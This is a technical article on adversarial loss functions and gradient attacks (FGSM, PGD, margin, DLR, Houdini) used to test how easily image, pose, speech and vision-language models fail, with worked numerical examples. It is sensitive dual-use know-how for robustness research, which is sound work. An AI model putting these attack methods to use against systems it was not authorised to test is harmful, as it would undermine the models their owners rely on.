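# Adversarial loss functions: non-targeted, targeted, guided and hybrid

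## Adversarial inputs and the four families of loss

An adversarial loss function gives the number that an attack on a machine-learning model raises or lowers as it searches for an input on which the model fails. Such an adversarial input is an image, recording or text that someone has altered, within set limits, so that a trained model gives a wrong or unwanted output. Engineers run these attacks on their own models to find out how easily they fail, and they call the model under test the victim model. The choice of loss influences which failure the attack finds. With the same model, photograph and limits, changing the loss may change whether the model labels a cat as a dog or as a ship.

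Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, correctly labelled a panda, and shifted its pixel values by .007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The network labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

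Croce and Hein (2020) formally define an adversarial input in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. For an image $x$ that the model correctly assigns to class $c$, another image $z$ is an adversarial input if the model's highest score for $z$ belongs to a class other than $c$, $z$ lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, and every pixel of $z$ is in the permitted range. The requirement that the model classifies $x$ correctly matters because moving an already misclassified image to the nearest boundary between classes might correct the error, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in their survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

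The distance $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. For images the usual measure is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which caps the change to each pixel separately. With a budget of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a pixel of value 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every pixel may change by the full 8 at once. Other tests cap the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the number of pixels that change. These caps only approximate what testers usually care about, which is whether a person would notice the change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expresses the budget as a set of allowed perturbations and calls for better measures of perceptual similarity. Some attacks don't require the input to be close to any particular original. A poster or a pair of patterned spectacle frames, for example,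 only has to avoid looking suspicious.

Goodfellow and his co-authors used a linear model to explain why such small changes work. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of $n$ input values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$. Suppose an image has 150,000 colour values, the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01 and each value moves by 0.007. The sum then rises by 10.5, although each value contributes only 0.00007 on average. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. This is one of several explanations, and Wiyatno and colleagues treat the cause as an open question. Another explanation is that models rely on patterns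 in the data that are useful for prediction but fragile.

### Logits, probabilities and gradients

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, a classifier with four classes might be given a photograph of a cat.

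| Class | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (true) | 4 | 54.6 | 0.696 |
| Dog | 3 | 20.1 | 0.256 |
| Truck | 1 | 2.7 | 0.035 |
| Ship | 0 | 1.0 | 0.013 |

The classifier answers "cat", which leads "dog" by one logit.

An attack either changes the model's answer or fails, so an attacker can't use success alone to tell whether a small change to the image helped. A tiny change to one pixel might lower the cat logit from 4 to 3.99, which is progress, but the answer is still "cat". Attackers therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that rises or falls as the model gets closer to failing. The most familiar is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class, which engineers also use to train classifiers. For the cat photograph it is 0.36, and it would rise to 1.20 if an attack brought the cat probability down to 0.30. *Boosting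 Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) still describes cross-entropy as the loss that attacks often maximise.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. It is computed by backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients in training. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the weights and gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, and must either use many queries to estimate a useful direction in which to change the image, or build the adversarial input on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the victim model.

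### From a loss to a changed image

The simplest way to use the gradient is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the image. The method raises each pixel value with a positive gradient by the full budget and lowers each one with a negative gradient by the same amount. With a budget of 8, a pixel of value 100 becomes 108 or 92. The method ignores the size of each gradient entry because, when the budget limits each pixel separately, a linear function increases most if every pixel changes by the full budget.

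On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one such step with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range made a maxout network (a type of neural network then in use) misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget is large, but people can still read the digits because they are close to pure black and white. These results are for undefended models from 2014. The method's weakness is that a gradient is reliable only near the point where the attacker computed it. If a model's loss curves sharply, one long step can produce an input that is useless for the attack.

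Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the long step with many short ones and recomputes the gradient after each one. The procedure for an $\ell_\infty$ budget is as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the victim model on the current image and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign if the loss is to rise, or against it if the loss is to fall.
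5. Project: pull any pixel value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid range.
6. Return to the second step, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, for a loss that the attack raises, each round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}))\right)$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection. Consider the pixel of value 100 again, with a budget of 8 and a step of 3. If its gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient turns negative after the second round, the pixel goes back to 103 instead, a correction that FGSM cannot make. FGSM is PGD with a single round, a start at the original image and a step equal to the whole budget. (The word "descent" is a convention. Raising a loss is the same as descending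 on its negative.)

PGD's procedure is the same whichever loss the attacker uses, which makes it convenient for comparing losses, but it also means that a good search can optimise a poor loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on cross-entropy from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better solutions. The clustering is good evidence that the search was consistent on those models, but it reveals little about whether cross-entropy was the right loss to maximise. Croce and Hein later named cross-entropy and PGD's fixed step size as reasons the attack can overestimate a model's robustness.

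*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes attacks on several trained classifiers with an automated version of PGD. In preliminary runs, the researchers maximised cross-entropy with a budget of 255 out of 255, so every pixel could take any value. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the attack, should then be zero, since the attacker can replace the image with one of a different class. On one model it stayed above zero even after extensive tuning, which can only have been a failure of the attack. The researchers then switched to a loss based on the difference between logits.

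### The four families

Wiyatno and Xu (2019) sorted adversarial losses into four families in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*. They wanted posters that would make a tracking system lose the person it was following. The existing vocabulary fit this problem awkwardly because the tracker outputs a box, given as four coordinates, rather than a class. The box can be too large, too small or in the wrong place, to any degree.

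A non-targeted loss pushes the output away from the correct one, without favouring any particular wrong output. Wiyatno and Xu defined it as the victim model's own training loss, which the attack maximises, but other writers use the term for any loss with the same aim. A targeted loss pulls the output towards one chosen wrong output. Wiyatno and Xu defined it as the training loss computed against that chosen output, which the attack minimises. A guided loss steers a measurable property of the output without specifying the exact output. For the tracker, they used the area of the box, so the attack could shrink the box regardless of its position. A hybrid loss is a weighted sum of losses from the other families.

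Applied to the cat photograph, the families come to this:

| Family | What the attacker wants | Answers that satisfy it | Lead to overcome, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted | Not "cat" | Dog, truck, ship | 1 (dog) |
| Targeted | "Ship" | Ship | 4 |
| Guided | Any vehicle | Truck, ship | 3 (truck) |
| Hybrid | Not "cat", plus a weighted preference for vehicles | Depends on the test's criterion | Depends on the weights |

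The last column is only a rough guide to difficulty. It measures how far apart the scores are at the start, not how readily a change in the pixels moves them, and on some photographs "truck" may be easier to reach than "dog". It still shows the trade-off between an easy attack and a specific result. The non-targeted attacker has the smallest gap to close and will often end at "dog", which may or may not be a failure worth reporting. A targeted attacker who wants "ship" has to get past three other classes, and an image that the model labels "truck" counts as a miss. The hybrid attacker has to decide how to balance demands that conflict. Raising the dog logit helps with "not cat" but does nothing for "a vehicle", so the loss weights determine how much of the budget goes to it.

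Wiyatno and Xu justified guided losses by citing the "optimization rigidity of targeted losses, and weak guidance from the non-targeted loss". In an attack on a tracker, a targeted loss requires one exact set of four box coordinates, even though thousands of other boxes would make the tracker lose the person just as well. A non-targeted loss only pushes the box away from the correct position, and some of the many ways to do that leave the tracker half on the person and able to recover. A guided loss uses an attribute such as the box's area to give the search a direction without specifying an exact box. Whether this helps in practice depends on the attribute, since in their trial one guided loss beat the non-targeted baseline and its opposite did worse.

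Wiyatno and Xu claim only the name of the family, which they call "newly-coined". They acknowledge that similar ideas had already appeared in an attack on classifiers by Carlini and Wagner and in DeepBillboard, which altered roadside billboards so that a self-driving model would predict the wrong steering angle. They also list the Carlini and Wagner attack as an example of a hybrid loss, which suggests that the boundaries between the families are loose.

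The boundaries between non-targeted, guided and targeted attacks are even less distinct on a classifier. A guided attack that accepts any wrong class has the same goal as a non-targeted attack, and one that accepts only a single class has the same goal as a targeted attack. A guided attack toward "any vehicle" falls between the two, and how close it is to either depends on how many classes there are and how many of them are vehicles. A guided attack on an attribute such as the area of a box does not reduce to a targeted attack in this way, because no value of the area specifies one particular box.

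The families also cause confusion because they classify losses, while most of the literature classifies goals. The Hot/Cold attack, by Rozsa and colleagues, raises the logit of a chosen "hot" class and lowers that of the true, "cold" one. Wiyatno and Xu put it under hybrid losses because it combines a pull and a push. A survey they published with colleagues a month after the tracker paper sorts every attack it covers as targeted, non-targeted or both, and lists Hot/Cold as targeted because the attacker has one class in mind. The hybrid and targeted labels are both correct. Li, Ma and Jiang (2025) use the same two-way division in *AIM*, a paper on attacks that transfer between models. Work that fits the definition of a guided loss may therefore appear in print as targeted, as untargeted, or without any label.

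### Other attacks called "guided"

Conversely, many attacks with "guided" in the title do not use a guided loss in this sense. With a guided loss, the attacker chooses a measurable property of the model's output and pushes it in a particular direction. In the attacks below, the guidance comes from somewhere else.

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, take the guidance from the model's output on the clean image. Their loss is non-targeted. It raises the most probable wrong class relative to the true one and adds a term for the squared distance between the model's probabilities on the clean and altered images. The weight of the extra term shrinks to zero during the run, so it affects only the earlier steps. Suppose that after a few steps the cat example has moved to probabilities of 0.60, 0.33, 0.05 and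 0.02. Dog has gained about 0.074 and ship about 0.007. The gradient of the extra term weights the push on each class by these differences, so dog gets about ten times the push that ship gets. The term therefore reinforces whatever drift has already begun, much as momentum would, but the attacker has not chosen dog as a target. One of the paper's figures nevertheless uses the label "guided loss", which makes this the easiest case to mistake for the family that Wiyatno and Xu defined.

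In *AIM*, Li and colleagues train a generator, a network that turns a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass, and give it a second image as a guide. For a targeted attack, the guiding image shows the target class, and the loss pulls the adversarial image's logits and internal features towards those of the guide. For an untargeted attack, the guiding images come from an incorrect class. The method therefore covers both the targeted and untargeted families, and "guided" describes the generator's input.

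The largest group is called "attention-guided". An attention map marks the regions of an image that matter most to the model's decision, and attacks use it in different ways. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) extracts a map once, before the attack begins, and uses it only to decide which regions to change and in what order, starting with the most sensitive. The method is added to existing attacks. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) attacks models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. Its untargeted objective is to make the altered image's features as different as possible from the clean image's, and it uses attention to keep the changes sparse and hard to notice.

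An older method, the Attention-guided Transfer Attack, does include the attention map in its objective. According to *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (2025), it searches for an input whose attention map differs as much as possible from the unaltered image's. This is closer to a guided loss, since the attacker steers a measurable quantity. But that quantity is inside the model, and the attack does not aim for a particular wrong output.

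*PA-Attack* (2026) also acts on internal features, those of a vision-language model's image encoder. One loss term pushes these features away from those of the clean image. Another, called a "guidance loss", anchors the attack to a prototype, a representative set of features. The prototype furthest from the clean image worked best. The stated purpose is general degradation across many tasks, which is a non-targeted aim in the four-family classification.

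## Deciding what counts as a failure before choosing a loss

A robustness test needs a success criterion, which decides whether an altered input made the model fail, and a surrogate loss for the attack to optimise. The criterion is simple for a classifier. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model's label is wrong, and a targeted attack succeeds if the label is the one the attacker chose. Every targeted success is therefore also a non-targeted success. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that attack papers tend to report targeted results and defence papers non-targeted ones, because that is the stronger claim in each case.

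### Criteria for outputs other than labels

A model that outputs coordinates, regions or text is usually slightly wrong even without an attack, so a tester can't usefully count every difference from the correct output as a failure. The tester has to choose a measure of task error and a threshold on it. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) attacked models for three such tasks and used the measure that researchers in each field already used to judge their models.

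| Task | Measure | Example | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pose estimation | Share of joints placed within half a head's size of their true position | With a head size of 40 pixels, an error of 19 pixels is acceptable and one of 21 is not | Half the joints correct |
| Semantic segmentation (a class for every pixel) | Overlap of predicted and true regions, averaged over classes | 800 road pixels found, 100 missed and 100 wrongly added give 800/1000, or 0.8 | Overlap cut by half |
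| Speech recognition | Word error rate: substituted, deleted and inserted words, divided by the true length | Two wrong words in a ten-word sentence give 20% | Error rate at a fixed budget |

The last column contains two kinds of test. For pose and segmentation, Cisse and colleagues set a level of damage and measured how much the image had to change to reach it. For speech, they set the permitted change and measured the damage. Both tests are reasonable, but their results can't be compared directly. Tests of object trackers, which usually measure the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, require the same choice.

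An established measure may still miss the failure that matters. In one of the pose attacks, the share of correct joints fell from 81.25% to zero in 55 iterations. Yet Cisse and colleagues noted that the poses predicted for attacked images still looked plausible overall. Typical errors were imprecise joints, confusion between left and right limbs, and joints combined from several people. If a system only has to detect falls, swapping the left and right legs might not matter, and a score of zero would overstate the failure.

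Failure is even harder to define for free text, because no formula measures whether a chatbot's answer is objectionable. Testers often use another model as a judge, so its mistakes become part of the criterion. Robey (2024), in his doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and responses, and counted false positives and false negatives separately. A judge with many false positives makes an attack look stronger than it is.

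### Testing whether a loss fits the criterion

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, even though almost all of the original papers had included attacks adapted to the defence. They call the loss function the key component of such an attack and require it to be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always gives a stronger attack. A tester can check whether raising the loss would always raise the success rate under the chosen criterion.

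When a loss is hard to optimise, more steps, new starting points or a different search method may help. They don't fix an inconsistent loss, because an attack can reach its exact maximum and still fail. Tramèr and colleagues list consistency among the lessons of five of the thirteen cases, and they advise against extra loss terms unless the attack needs them. Suppose a defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack must both cause a wrong label and avoid detection. If the attacker simply sums a score for each requirement, the total can rise because the input looks less suspicious, even though the model still labels it correctly.

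Cross-entropy has a subtler version of this defect, which Robey traces to its role in training. Engineers train classifiers on losses that are upper bounds on the classification error, because lowering an upper bound forces the error down. An attacker wants to raise the error, but raising an upper bound does not force the error up.

Robey illustrates the problem with two possible outputs of a classifier. With ten classes, one altered image could give the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The true class still wins, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another altered image could give the true class 0.49, one rival 0.51 and the rest zero. This image is misclassified, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. Maximising cross-entropy therefore favours the first image, where the attack's budget goes to spreading probability over nine rivals, although only one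 needed to overtake the true class. The mismatch grows with the number of classes. With a thousand, a nearly uniform but correct output has a cross-entropy of almost 6.9.

### A counterexample with three classes

These two outputs show that cross-entropy can rank images wrongly, but a real model might never offer the attacker that choice. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give a complete example, which Robey's thesis repeats. The model is linear, with two input values and three classes:

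$$f(x_1, x_2) = (-x_2,\; -x_1,\; x_1)$$

The input is $(0, -1)$, so the logits are $(1, 0, 0)$ and the model correctly answers class 1. The attacker may add any change $(\eta_1, \eta_2)$ whose Euclidean length is at most 0.8. The logits then become

$$(1 - \eta_2,\; -\eta_1,\; \eta_1)$$

Raising $\eta_2$ lowers the true class's logit. Raising $\eta_1$ lifts class 3 and pushes class 2 down by the same amount.

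Cross-entropy depends on the two wrong classes through the sum $e^{-\eta_1} + e^{\eta_1}$. Near $\eta_1 = 0$ this sum hardly changes, because the increase in one term nearly cancels the decrease in the other. Maximizing cross-entropy therefore means putting the whole budget into $\eta_2$. This lowers the true logit to 0.2, which is still the highest.

The margin is the highest wrong logit minus the true one, so a positive value means the model is wrong. For class 3 it equals $\eta_1 + \eta_2 - 1$. Both parts of the change now count equally, so the best choice is to split the budget evenly, with $\eta_1 = \eta_2 = 0.8/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.57. Together they contribute 1.13, which is enough to overcome the lead of 1.

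| Input | Change | Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.55 | −1.00 | Class 1 |
| Cross-entropy maximised | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | −0.20 | Class 1 |
| Margin maximised | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | 0.13 | Class 3 |

The successful input has the lower cross-entropy. Restarts would not help, since $(0, 0.8)$ is already the best possible solution for that loss. The same calculation gives this result for every budget above 0.71 and below 1. The result requires at least three classes. With two, cross-entropy rises whenever the margin does, so maximising either gives the same answer.

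Robey, Latorre and colleagues also prove that the margin cannot fail in this way on any classifier. If the largest margin within the budget is positive, the input that attains it is adversarial, and if that margin is negative, no such input exists. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the true maximum, which no one can ensure for a deep network.

The BETA attack runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, three models trained on adversarial inputs had robust accuracy of 45.9 to 48.4% under 40 steps of PGD and 43.6 to 44.8% under ten steps of BETA. This result supports using the margin, but extra computation may explain part of the difference, because nine searches of ten steps take more computation than 40 steps of PGD. On nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 models on a public leaderboard,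 robust accuracy under a 30-step BETA was within 0.17 percentage points of that under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks, and BETA ran about five times faster on average.

### Which losses separate correct from wrong outputs

Cross-entropy and the margin differ in whether there is a threshold value of the loss that every wrong output reaches and every correct output stays below. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, worked out the ranges for several common losses, counting a tie for the highest score as an error.

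| Loss | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $K$ classes | Between 0 and $\log K$ | Above $\log 2$ | Only if $K = 2$ |
| Margin | Below 0 | 0 or above | 0 |
| Difference of logits ratio | Below 0 | 0 or above | 0 |

The difference of logits ratio is the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. With ten classes, a cross-entropy between 0.69 and 2.30 can come from either a correct or a wrong output. With three classes, this overlap runs from 0.69 to 1.10, and both attacked inputs in the counterexample fall within it. The failed attack reached a cross-entropy of 0.97 and the successful one reached 0.92.

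A fixed threshold makes a loss reliable for judging a single input, but not for comparing models by average loss. Suppose model A classifies every attacked input correctly, each with a margin of −0.01. Model B misclassifies 99 out of 100, each with a margin of 0.1, and classifies the last one correctly with a margin of −100. The average is −0.01 for A and about −0.90 for B, so B looks more robust even though it misclassifies almost every input.

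Le and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for cross-entropy, the margin and the difference of logits ratio. They also prove that a loss ranks all possible models by their robust accuracy only if it is a positive multiple of the error count, plus a constant that may depend on the label. Such a loss is flat except where the answer changes, so its gradient cannot guide an attack. Their setting lets the attacker share a budget across a data set, and includes the usual fixed budget per input as a special case.

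The proofs allow any scoring function, even a contrived one, so they don't show how often reversals occur in practice. The paper's evidence on trained networks is modest. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 classifier with eight others. On the ordinary test images, they point to one of the eight that had both higher robust accuracy and higher cross-entropy under attack than the first classifier. To produce complete reversals, with one model always wrong and the other always right, they selected individual images. Their own method uses a surrogate to search for candidate inputs and then counts actual errors. A tester can do the same with any loss, and should keep an input that meets the failure criterion even if a later step finds one with a higher loss.

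### Houdini: building the loss from the task's own measure

For pose, segmentation and speech, the mismatch can be larger than it is for classifiers, because engineers train these models on losses with only a loose connection to the final measure. A pose model, for example, learns to reproduce a map of probable joint positions pixel by pixel, while the test counts joints within a set distance. The count has no useful gradient. Cisse and colleagues designed Houdini to bring it into the loss anyway:

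$$L = P(\gamma > s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{wrong}}) \times \text{task error}$$

Here $s_{\text{true}}$ and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ are the model's scores for the correct output and for a particular wrong one, and $\gamma$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The task error is that of the wrong output, such as its word error rate. The probability is 0.02 when the correct output leads by 2, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and 0.98 when the wrong output leads by 2. For a wrong transcription with a word error rate of 60%, the corresponding losses are 0.01, 0.30 and 0.59. The loss is a lower bound on the task error and approaches it as the wrong output's lead grows, whereas cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error.

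The formal definition uses the model's current prediction as the wrong output. Before an attack, that prediction is often correct, so its task error is zero and the loss gives no direction. The attacker must then supply a wrong output. For pose estimation, Cisse and colleagues used the highest-scoring position outside the permitted distance. For non-targeted speech attacks, they always used the phrase "Forty Two", but they judged success by word error rate and did not require the model to output that phrase.

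"Houdini: Fooling Deep Structured Prediction Models" compares the Houdini loss with each model's own training loss. The pose tests used 3,000 images and the segmentation tests used street scenes. The table gives the root-mean-square change to the pixels when half the joints were correct in the pose tests, or when the overlap had halved in the segmentation tests.

| Attack | Training loss | Houdini | Reduction |
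|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, non-targeted | 0.0048 | 0.0037 | 23% |
| Pose, targeted | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 2% |
| Segmentation, non-targeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 30% |
| Segmentation, targeted | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 27% |

Houdini drove the share of correct joints to zero in about 100 iterations, while the training loss had not matched that after 300. On 2,620 speech recordings, the model's word error rate was 12% without an attack. At the smallest budget tested, the training loss raised it to 20% and Houdini raised it to about 46%. Targeted speech attacks were much harder. When the chosen sentence sounded very different from the original, the model produced a wrong transcription that did not necessarily resemble the chosen sentence.

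These 2017 results on undefended models show that the training loss was a poor choice for most of these attacks, but they are weaker evidence that the task measure itself made the difference. In Houdini's gradient, the task error only scales the term that raises the wrong output's score and lowers the correct one's. PGD with a per-value budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so for a single pair of outputs this scaling has no effect on the step. It can matter when the attacker sums the loss over many joints or pixels, because it then influences which of them get more of the budget. Otherwise the task measure enters mainly through the choice of the wrong output. Cisse and colleagues did not test a plain difference between the two scores, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the task error and how much from comparing two outputs directly.

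## Non-targeted losses

Tests of image classifiers mostly use one of three non-targeted losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss or the difference of logits ratio (DLR). All three reward an attack for lowering the true class's logit relative to those of the other classes. They differ in how they weight the wrong classes and in how they respond to the overall scale of the logits. The response to scale can determine whether an attack works at all.

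### The three formulas on one photograph

For an input with true class $y$ and logits $z$, the losses are

$$\text{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

$$\text{Margin} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Many papers call the margin the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. Croce and Hein introduced DLR in 2020.

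The gradients with respect to the image combine the gradients of the individual logits in different proportions. For cross-entropy and the margin they are

$$\nabla \text{CE} = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

$$\nabla \text{Margin} = \nabla z_{\text{rival}} - \nabla z_y$$

where "rival" is the highest-scoring wrong class. For DLR, on an input that the model still classifies correctly, the gradient is

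$$\nabla \text{DLR} = \frac{(z_y - z_{\pi_3})\nabla z_{\pi_2} - (z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_3})\nabla z_y - (z_y - z_{\pi_2})\nabla z_{\pi_3}}{(z_y - z_{\pi_3})^2}$$

The cat photograph, with logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0, gives the following values. The last four columns show how fast each loss rises as each logit rises.

| Loss | Value | Cat (true) | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.362 | −0.304 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
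| Margin | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.333 | −0.222 | 0.333 | −0.111 | 0 |

The relative sizes of the values in a row matter more than their absolute sizes, because PGD under a per-pixel budget uses only the sign of the final gradient. Cross-entropy pushes every wrong class up in proportion to its probability, so dog gets about 84% of the upward push. The margin loss doesn't push truck or ship in either direction. DLR pushes truck down, because a lower third logit makes the denominator larger and brings the ratio closer to zero. DLR is therefore higher for images on which the top two classes are close together and the rest are far behind.

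DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-highest logit. If it used the second-highest instead, the denominator on a correctly classified input would equal the true class's lead over the next class. The numerator is the negative of that lead, so the loss would be −1 for every such input and its gradient would be zero.

### What happens when the logits grow

Multiplying all of a model's logits by a positive constant does not change its answers, but it does change the probabilities and therefore the cross-entropy. If the cat photograph's logits become 40, 30, 10 and 0, the model still answers "cat", but the probability of "dog" falls from 0.256 to 0.000045.

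| | Original logits | Logits times ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.362 | 0.000045 |
| Its slope on the cat logit | −0.304 | −0.000045 |
| Margin | −1 | −10 |
| DLR | −0.333 | −0.333 |

The slope on the cat logit is about 6,700 times smaller. Each logit is now ten times as sensitive to the pixels, so the gradient that reaches the image through the cat logit is only about 670 times smaller. The margin's gradient with respect to the image grows tenfold, and DLR's stays the same.

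An attack that uses only the gradient's sign can work with a small gradient, unless the computer rounds it to zero. In single precision, the usual number format, this happens in two stages. Once the true class leads by about 17 logits, its probability rounds to exactly 1, and the term that pushes it down becomes zero. The terms that push the wrong classes up become zero only at a larger lead. If the cat logits were multiplied by 200, the probability of "dog" would be about $10^{-87}$, which single precision rounds to zero. PGD would then have no direction to follow and would stop moving, which would make the model look robust.

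Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy, first on the original model and then on copies with all logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits does not change the model's decisions, but it was enough to make the robustness estimate much more accurate.

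Their larger comparison shows how much the choice of loss mattered on the same model, which classified 81.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The gradient of cross-entropy had vanished, so six versions of PGD with different step sizes and momentum settings all left robust accuracy at 78.9%, as did the researchers' improved search method. Switching to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy to about 40%, and switching to DLR lowered it to 44.5%.

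Very small logits can also cause problems. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks. Two had logits so close to zero that their highest probability on any image was below 0.51. If the cat photograph's logits were divided by ten, the probabilities would be 0.30, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.20, and cross-entropy would push up the ship logit almost as hard as the dog logit. Much of the attack's budget would then go to classes that are unlikely to become the model's prediction.

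On Jin and Rinard's model, one of these two, an attack using ordinary cross-entropy left 52.3% robust accuracy. Rescaling the logits before computing the loss lowered this to 18.3%. Scale can't be the model's only problem, because the margin loss still left 47.8%, even though multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change the sign of its gradient. The DLR loss left 21.3%.

### The comparison over 43 models

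Croce and Hein also compared the losses on 43 models trained for robustness under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, most of them on CIFAR-10 and the rest on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used ordinary PGD, PGD with momentum, and their own Auto-PGD (APGD), each with 100 iterations and five restarts. APGD starts with large steps. At set points, it halves the step size if the loss has not been rising often enough, then continues from the best input found so far.

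| Average robust accuracy | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-step PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Here a lower number means a stronger attack. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin or DLR loss lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, whereas replacing the search method lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. It is less clear whether margin or DLR is stronger, because they were practically equal with a fixed step size and DLR did better only with APGD.

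These averages do not show the large differences between models. The table below gives robust accuracy under APGD for six of the CIFAR-10 models, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Unaltered images | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, 2020, without adversarial training | 94 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 81 | 79 | 40 | 45 |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019, second model | 93 | 68 | 64 | 37 |
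| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 90 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Alayrac and colleagues, 2019 | 86 | 60 | 61 | 62 |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87 | 45 | 46 | 46 |

The first three models account for about 3.5 of the 5.5 points between the cross-entropy and DLR averages. On the last three, the losses are within about two points of one another, and cross-entropy is the strongest on two. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what a tester will gain on an ordinary model. They mainly show that cross-entropy occasionally fails badly, and a tester can't know in advance whether a new defence is one of those cases.

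The same caution applies to DLR's lead of 0.93 points over the margin, which comes entirely from three models, the two by Wang and Zhang and one by Zhang and Xu. On the other 40, the margin was slightly stronger on average. Croce and Hein took the best result from any version of the search and found that the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model, but never more than 5 points better. They concluded that DLR was comparable to the margin "but with less severe failure cases", which refers to reliability rather than typical strength.

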